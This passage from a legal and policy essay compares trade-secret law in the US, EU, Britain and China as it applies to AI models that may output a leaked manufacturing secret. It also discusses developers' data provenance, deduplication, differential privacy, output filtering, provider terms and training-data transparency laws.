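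Megarry held that a claim without a contract normally requires that the information was confidential, that the defendant received it in circumstances that created an obligation of confidence, and that the defendant used it without permission to the owner's detriment. The obligation arises if any reasonable person in the defendant's position would have realised that the information was given in confidence.

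Nobody gave the memo to the developer in case A, so the outcome depends on when the law binds someone who had no dealings with the owner. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Vestergaard Frandsen A/S v Bestnet Europe Limited* (2013). Trine Sig left Vestergaard, which made insecticidal mosquito nets, and helped found a competitor. A former Vestergaard consultant developed the competitor's nets using Vestergaard's secret techniques. Sig had never learned the techniques, and she only found out during the litigation that they had been used.

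The court unanimously held that she wasn't liable. The action is based on conscience, so a defendant is liable only if she has information that she has agreed or knows is confidential, or takes part in something she knows involves the misuse of such information. Taking a risk isn't enough, and the court would have treated her as wilfully blind only if she had been dishonest.

This test favours defendants more than the American "reason to know" standard. A deployer that has never seen the memo is in much the same position as Sig. The developer's position is different because it has the memo in its files, and the adhesive maker could argue that any reasonable person holding a document marked "internal only" would have realised it was confidential. Before the letter arrives, a court could rule for either side. After that, the developer knows about the leak, and the two standards differ little.

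Britain implemented the Directive before leaving the EU, but it kept the older action for breach of confidence at the centre. Regulation 3 of *The Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018* makes acquiring, using or disclosing a secret unlawful where it is a breach of confidence. In the text that WIPO publishes, the regulations also adopt the EU's definition of infringing goods almost word for word, and regulation 16 lets an innocent holder ask to pay compensation instead. They contain no list of lawful acts. *The Trade Secrets Directive United Kingdom* (2024) says, "All acts are lawful unless they are unlawful." Case B is lawful simply because nobody breached a confidence.

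Megarry accepted that someone can build a confidential idea entirely from public material, but he thought the idea had to be a "product of the human brain". In case B, if someone stole the settings that a competitor's model had derived, the thief might argue that no human brain had produced them. That argument would probably fail under the 2018 regulations, because their definition of a trade secret has no such requirement.

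Megarry's discussion of the "springboard" doctrine is more useful for case C. Under that doctrine, someone who receives a secret in confidence can't use it to get a head start, even after the information becomes public. Megarry imagined a recipient who learns that a part should be made of aluminium instead of steel. To use the idea honestly, the recipient could hire someone else to rediscover it without mentioning aluminium, which Megarry called "artificial in the extreme". A company can now do nearly the same thing for a few hundred dollars, using a model that hasn't seen the secret. Megarry suspected that the real duty in commercial cases was not to use the information without paying for it.

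Later judges have dealt with the problem by limiting how long an order lasts. RPC's *Confidential information "oiled" progress of new product development* describes a case between Kerry and Bakkavor in which the judge accepted that others could in time develop a similar product without Kerry's information. He limited the injunction to the length of the head start Bakkavor had gained and let Bakkavor continue developing its own products. In case C, this reasoning could produce a ban of a few weeks.

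Owners have six years to sue in England, compared with three under the DTSA. The six-year period doesn't begin until the unlawful conduct stops, so it wouldn't start while the model was still unlawfully giving out the settings.

### China

China's main statute is the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, whose latest revision took effect on 15 October 2025. A side-by-side comparison of the old and new texts in *Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2025) shows that the trade secret provision, now Article 10, has barely changed. A third party infringes if it obtains, uses or discloses a secret when it knew or should have known that an employee, former employee or anyone else had taken or leaked it unlawfully. For case A, this is close to the American rule.

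The burden of proof is very different. Under Article 39, an owner first offers preliminary evidence that it protected the information and that someone infringed its rights. The defendant must then prove that the information isn't a trade secret. The defendant must also prove that it didn't infringe if the owner has evidence of any of the following:

- The defendant had a channel or opportunity to get the secret, and the information it used is substantially the same.
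- The defendant has disclosed or used the secret, or there is a risk that it will.
- The defendant infringed in some other way.

NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Countering Unfair Competition* traces this to the 2019 amendments, although some commentary presents it as new.

In the earlier calculation for case C, public clues left the odds even, and the adhesive maker lost because it had the burden of proof. Under the Chinese rule, the developer could lose on the same evidence. It might still argue that it had no reason to know of the leak, but Article 39 doesn't make clear who has to prove that.

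Even case B becomes risky for the developer. Independent derivation is lawful, but if a court accepts three exact figures in an answer as preliminary evidence of infringement, the developer has to prove that its model worked them out, which is very hard without good records.

In February 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces the statute, issued more detailed rules that took effect on 1 June. Cheng (2026), in *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations*, reports that they explicitly protect data and algorithms for the first time. Neither the rules nor the revised statute mentions AI, but several provisions, translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026), matter for models:

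- **Use.** Article 11 includes adjusting or improving business activities on the basis of a secret. This would make it easier to argue that training a specialist model is a use.
- **Knowledge.** Article 14 tells officials to consider how confidential the information was, how the third party got it, and industry practice. A developer would argue that crawling the web is normal practice in its industry.
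- **Secrecy.** Article 6 tests whether information was public at the time of the alleged infringement. A demonstration with a newer model would therefore prove little.
- **Orders.** Under Article 25, an order to stop generally lasts until the information is no longer a secret, not just until the head start has gone. Officials can also order an infringer to remove the secrets it obtained, which for a model might mean unlearning.

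SAMR can impose fines of up to 5 million yuan but can't award damages. China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) objects to commentators who call the rules "regulations", a term for higher-ranking instruments. A judge in a civil case applies the statute and might not adopt SAMR's broad definition of use. In serious cases of intentional infringement, the judge can award up to five times the loss or profit. Before the 2025 revision, such awards required malicious infringement.

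The revised statute also protects some data that isn't secret. Article 13 forbids a business to use fraud, coercion or circumvention of technical protections to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. China IP Law Update's *China’s National People’s Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) criticizes the revision for giving no guidance on distillation or on where training data may come from. Article 13 still seems to prohibit opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of a competitor's model, if a court accepts that those outputs are the competitor's data.

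### One model in several markets

| | United States | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is independent discovery lawful? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as it breaches no confidence | Generally yes |
| What must a third party have known? | Knew or had reason to know of the tainted source | Knew or ought to have known | Knew of the misuse; possibly less if it held the secret itself | Knew or should have known |
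| Can a court stop a holder that was innocent at first? | Yes, after notice, or order a royalty in exceptional cases | Yes, or order compensation instead | Yes, or order compensation instead | Yes, after notice; the statute and 2026 rules have no payment option |
| Who has the burden of proof? | Mostly the owner | Mostly the owner, under national rules | The owner | The defendant, once the owner has preliminary evidence |

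For a developer that serves all these markets, the sensible first response to the adhesive maker's letter is a worldwide filter. If the letter shows that a technician leaked the memo, the developer knows about the leak wherever its users are. Blocking the settings only in the United States would leave the developer exposed to liability elsewhere, and an answer given to a user in Munich could end the secret's protection in Ohio.

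The developer most needs good records for China, even if it trained the model elsewhere. Article 40 of the Chinese statute covers conduct abroad that disrupts the Chinese market and harms businesses there, so an adhesive maker with a Chinese business might sue in China. The public summaries of training data that the EU's AI Act requires could help it show that the developer had an opportunity to obtain the memo.

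## What developers and secret owners do with their data

Most of these disputes would depend on what both companies did with their data long before the adhesive maker sent its letter in January. A developer can make its model less likely to output the settings and keep records that show where an answer came from. The adhesive maker can keep the settings out of AI systems it doesn't control.

### Collecting the data

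The most useful record is a list of where each document came from, with the web address, the date and the crawler or supplier. It would show whether the memo came from a public forum, a customer's files or the adhesive maker's own server, which helps establish whether anyone obtained it by improper means and what the developer had reason to know. A developer that collected the memo from a site where hackers publish stolen files would have more reason to suspect it was stolen than one that found it on a forum about glue.

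Developers can exclude leak sites from their training data. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets when deciding which websites to exclude. That list covers counterfeiting and copyright, so it may not include a site where a ransomware gang posts a manufacturer's files. But a developer that already excludes pirate sites can't easily argue that excluding well-known leak sites is too much work.

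OpenAI also says it didn't design its crawler to get around paywalls or passwords, which helps show that it didn't use improper means. Neither precaution would exclude the technician's forum post. OpenAI's most relevant sources also include document-sharing services, where a careless employee might upload a company file.

Developers get some of their data from suppliers. OpenAI used private data sets from other companies, which it doesn't name. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Is Your AI Tool Quietly Destroying Your Trade Secrets?* (2026) warns that a supplier's data may contain someone else's secrets, which could lead to a misappropriation claim "regardless of intent". The law firm is right that intent doesn't matter, but the owner still has to show that the developer knew or had reason to know the secrets were stolen. A developer can ask each supplier to explain how it got the data and promise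 that it had the right to pass it on. Such a promise would be fair evidence that the developer had no reason to suspect a theft, unless the files obviously belonged to someone else.

Screening for marks such as "internal only" is harder, because they also appear on court exhibits and contract templates. If a training set has 10 billion pages and one in 10,000 has such a mark, reading the million marked pages for two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours. Software could instead drop them all, losing only 0.01% of the data. The model might get slightly worse at drafting contracts, and the software would miss a memo that the leaker had retyped without its heading. Still, the option of dropping marked pages weakens the developer's argument that it has too many labels to check. OpenAI says that its measures against illegal content may include keyword rules and AI classifiers, which could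 also look for such marks.

### Deduplication and differential privacy

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text before training. Models memorize repeated text much more often, so deduplication makes it less likely that the developer will disclose the settings. It doesn't affect whether the developer acquired the memo wrongfully.

Software that removes identical text would reduce fifty reposts of the memo to one, but it would keep a slide and an email that give the same temperature in different words. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, describe "entity-level memorization", in which a model links two items, such as a name and a phone number, without repeating any sentence from its training data. Zhou and colleagues found that this kind of memorization also depends on how often the items appear. A model could therefore still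 learn from the slide and the email to link the product's name with 184 °C.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Let D be a training set, D′ the same set with one document added, and M the training process, which involves some randomness. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε limits how much one document can matter, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding one document changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.72. If a model trained without the memo would give the settings in 0.01% of its answers, adding the memo could raise that to no more than about 0.027%. In the earlier example without this protection, the memo raised it to 5%.

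Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how far each document can change the weights in a training step and then adding random noise to the combined change. The noise makes the model less accurate, and the extra calculation slows training. OpenAI doesn't mention differential privacy in its summary for GPT-6 Astra.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the settings appear in several documents, because the factor multiplies with each one. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the limits are:

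| Documents containing the settings | Largest possible factor | Highest possible rate, starting from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.027% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 22,026 | No limit |

These are worst cases, and a real model may stay far below them. Deduplication helps by reducing the number of documents, but a developer can't promise much about a secret that many people have described in their own words.

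Differential privacy could also help a developer in case C. Under the but-for test, the memo counts as a cause only if it more than doubled the rate at which the model gives the settings. If ε is below about 0.69, a single document can't do that, because e^0.69 is about 2. The developer would have to prove that it trained the model this way and that the settings appeared only once.

### Tests and filters before release

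Before releasing a model, a developer can give it the openings of training documents and see whether it continues them word for word. Satvaty and colleagues report that researchers mostly use an opening of 50 tokens and check the next 50. This test would not detect that a model had memorized only the three settings. A better test would be to give the model the product's name and the additive and see whether it supplies the temperature.

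As the earlier timeline showed, the results can also give the developer reason to know about the memo before release.

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it, so it affects whether the developer discloses anything. Many filters look for text that matches the training data. Ippolito and colleagues found that measured memorization could double when they counted near copies as well as exact ones. A filter that catches only exact copies could therefore miss about half of what a model has memorized.

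Short facts are harder to filter, because a developer can't block every answer that contains "11 minutes". Before the letter arrives, a general filter can protect the memo's wording but does very little to protect its numbers. Afterwards, the developer can add a filter for questions about curing this type of adhesive.

### Handling a letter from an owner

Once a detailed letter arrives, the developer may become liable for further outputs, so it needs a procedure that works within days. A reasonable one would be:

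1. The developer publishes an address for such letters and agrees to keep their contents confidential. Otherwise an owner who sends the memo has the same problem as Trinidad, who shared her ideas with a company that had no duty to protect them.
2. A small team, separate from the people who build training sets, tries the prompts in the letter and saves every answer.
3. If the settings appear, the team blocks them temporarily.
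4. The team searches the training files for the memo and checks where it came from.
5. The developer tells the owner what it has decided, and either keeps the memo out of future training or removes the block.

The developer should also ask for evidence, such as a dated copy of the memo and the technician's confidentiality agreement. Otherwise a company could use a false claim to stop a model from giving competitors facts that the model had derived lawfully.

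Good records would also support a defence that the model worked out the information for itself. The most important records are dated lists of the data used in each stage of training, saved versions of the model, and the documents the system retrieved for an answer.

Records of conversations are harder to keep, because business customers often want the provider to delete them. The privacy software company Usercentrics says that OpenAI keeps business data sent through its API, the connection other companies' software uses, for at most 30 days unless the law requires longer. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations can choose to have none kept. An API answer from October could therefore be gone by January, and neither side could show who had received the settings. Even without conversation records, the developer could still put the engineer's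 question to a saved version of the model.

### The case against looking

A cautious lawyer might tell the developer not to screen its data at all, because screening and logs would mostly produce evidence for the people suing it. In the earlier timeline, the developer escaped liability for the October outputs because it didn't know about the memo. If screening software had marked the memo in April and nobody had acted, the adhesive maker could argue that the developer had reason to know from April on.

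This objection is a good one when screening is careless, since a list of a million marked pages that nobody deals with is probably worse than no list. It has little force against software that deletes marked pages automatically, because the developer then doesn't train on the memo and none of its staff have read it.

Not checking the data for secrets also gives a developer limited protection, because a letter from a secret's owner can still give it reason to know. The developer then has to search its files quickly, which is much harder without records of where the data came from. It would need the same records to meet its burden of proof in China. It makes more sense for the developer to screen only for things it is prepared to act on, and to record what it did.

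### Staff, retrieval systems and agents

The adhesive maker has to show that it took reasonable measures to protect its settings. Troutman Pepper Locke thinks courts increasingly ask whether a company addressed AI tools specifically, beyond having a general confidentiality policy. The cases it cites give this little support. Trinidad hadn't described any precautions. In *West Technology Group v. Sundstrom*, a company sued a former salesman who had used an AI transcription tool to record confidential meetings and still had access to the information after losing his job. In neither case did a court reject good general precautions because they didn't mention AI. The firm's view is still sensible as a prediction, because companies have known about the risk for years.

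In 2023, Samsung engineers uploaded source code to ChatGPT to check and improve it, and the company banned its staff from using the tool. A ban made more sense then, because OpenAI didn't yet sell an enterprise version of ChatGPT. A ban is now a weak precaution if staff ignore it, and about four in ten employees say they have put sensitive workplace information into AI tools without permission, according to a survey cited in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door When Data Is Fed to AI* (2026), an article by two specialists at the law firm Venable. The adhesive maker would do better to provide an approved tool and tell staff exactly what they must not type into any other tool.

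An approved tool can also spread a secret inside the company. Suppose the adhesive maker connects a chatbot to its internal files, including the restricted one. If the chatbot searches every file regardless of who is asking, a sales trainee who asks about curing could get the settings. The chatbot has to check that the user may read a document before adding it to the prompt. OpenAI lets business customers choose which internal sources to connect, so the simplest precaution is not to connect the restricted file.

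AI agents can keep memories, logs and summaries from one task to the next. A technician might ask an agent to summarise the curing file on Monday, and on Thursday the agent might include the 184 °C figure from it in an email to a supplier. Deleting the file wouldn't delete the summary. Bloomberg Law's article recommends keeping confidential material out of such systems unless the company controls them and can enforce deletion.

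The article also goes too far in claiming that secrecy is lost as soon as information enters a system designed to retain and reuse it. It relies on *Waymo v. Uber*, where the court treated the mixing of Waymo's designs into Uber's engineering work as irreparable harm. But irreparable harm is a reason to grant an injunction, which makes little sense unless there is still a secret to protect. The article also relies on the Everalbum settlement, which was about photographs, not trade secrets.

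### What providers' terms allow

The risk from a chatbot depends heavily on which version an employee uses. OpenAI may train on conversations from individuals' ChatGPT and Codex accounts, depending on their settings and whether they have opted out. It doesn't train by default on customers' data from its business services, including ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise also decide how long the service keeps their data.

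Anthropic's terms similarly distinguish between consumer and commercial services. In 2025 it changed its consumer terms so that it could train on users' conversations unless they opted out, whereas previously they had to opt in (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). It also extended the time it keeps data to five years for users who allow training (Anthropic, 2025). The update didn't apply to its commercial services (Plushcap, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*).

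ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic train on material even after a user opts out, if the user gives feedback on it or Anthropic flags it for safety review. A technician who had opted out could still allow Anthropic to train on the settings by rating an answer that contained them.

An enterprise contract should cover more than training. The adhesive maker should ask how long the provider keeps prompts, logs and any index it builds from company files, and whether outside contractors may read conversations. It should also get a promise of confidentiality, because a promise not to train on the data doesn't stop the provider from sharing it.

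### Checking a model without revealing the secret

The adhesive maker can test whether popular models reveal its curing settings, but it could disclose them if its prompts include them. Its chemist should ask how to cure an adhesive of this type, not whether 184 °C for 11 minutes is right, and then use a separate computer to compare the answers with the secret settings. She can run open-weight models on the company's own machines, so no prompt leaves the company. For other models, she should use an account whose terms prohibit training on her questions.

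Even if each question is harmless, three thousand questions about one additive would suggest that the additive matters, so she should mix in questions about other products. If the company planted a random reference number in the memo, she can safely ask about that instead, because the number is worthless to a competitor.

Testing could also create evidence against the owner. If a model derives the settings from public sources, a competitor could later use the test records to argue that the settings are readily ascertainable. If the test points to a leak, the three-year period for suing under the DTSA may start to run. The adhesive maker should probably still test, because it can't send the developer a detailed letter about outputs it has never seen.

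### Whether training-data summaries help

California and the EU now require developers to publish information about their training data. Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 3111* has required developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of that data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 12 required topics, including the sources or owners of the data sets, when the developer collected them and whether it bought or licensed them.

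xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law. It argued that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation, forcing it to speak and using terms too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land (2026) reports that he accepted that training sets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's description of its own too general. In a passage that Foley Hoag quote, he wrote that xAI had "not identified any dataset or approach to cleaning and using datasets" that differed from its competitors'. xAI therefore failed for much the same reason as owners who can't say what their secret is.

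The judge thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech argument, but this wasn't enough to suspend the law. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and hadn't published a decision by 28 November. xAI argues that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources. California replies that it asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI still hasn't named a secret it would have to publish.

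OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* shows how general these descriptions can be. It covers "trillions of tokens" in a few paragraphs, including public data and data from partners and users, collected since about 2018. A secret owner could not tell from this whether OpenAI had copied a particular forum or memo.

The EU's AI Act requires more detail. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), large developers must summarise the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. OpenAI listed only types of site for GPT-6 Astra. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reviewed 39 summaries for *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

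Better summaries are possible. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a later count of 80 summaries, gave the French company Pleias A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and gave GPT-6 Astra C+ and D+. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent those requests, its first formal ones, on 24 August 2026. The office can seek fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But stricter enforcement wouldn't help the adhesive maker much, because an obscure forum is unlikely to be in the top 10% of domains and the AI Office doesn't check whether a developer used a particular document.

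The summaries do offer two clues. OpenAI says its crawler collected data for GPT-6 Astra from about March 2013 to May 2026, so if the memo first appeared online in July 2026, the crawler probably didn't collect it for this model. The memo could still have been in other data, for which the summary gives no firm end date. OpenAI also names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that anyone can search by address, so the adhesive maker could check whether it includes the forum post. Finding the post there would suggest, but not prove, that the model was trained on it, because AIAL notes that most developers don't say which version of Common Crawl they used, and the developer might have filtered out the page.

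A complete public list of training content could help competitors find secrets. In March 2026, the European Parliament called for an itemised list of all copyrighted content used in training, according to the law firm Steptoe. Copyright usually protects a company memo, so such a list might include the memo's title and address, which would lead competitors to the settings in it.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that transparency laws won't make developers accountable while the practices and reasons behind their systems stay hidden. The same problem arises with trade secrets. To show what a developer had reason to know, the adhesive maker needs to learn how the developer screened its data and what it did with warnings. Neither law clearly requires the developer to publish this.

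A private answer would help the owner more than a public list. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. This is voluntary and covers works that rightholders put online themselves, so a developer could argue that it excludes a leaked memo. The adhesive maker could instead send the developer a cryptographic hash of the whole memo. Unlike a hash of the three settings, this would be practically impossible to reverse by guessing, because the memo is much longer. A match would show that the developer had an exact copy, but no match would prove little, because changing a single space produces a different hash. Developers have little reason to offer such a service, since every match would give an owner evidence against them.
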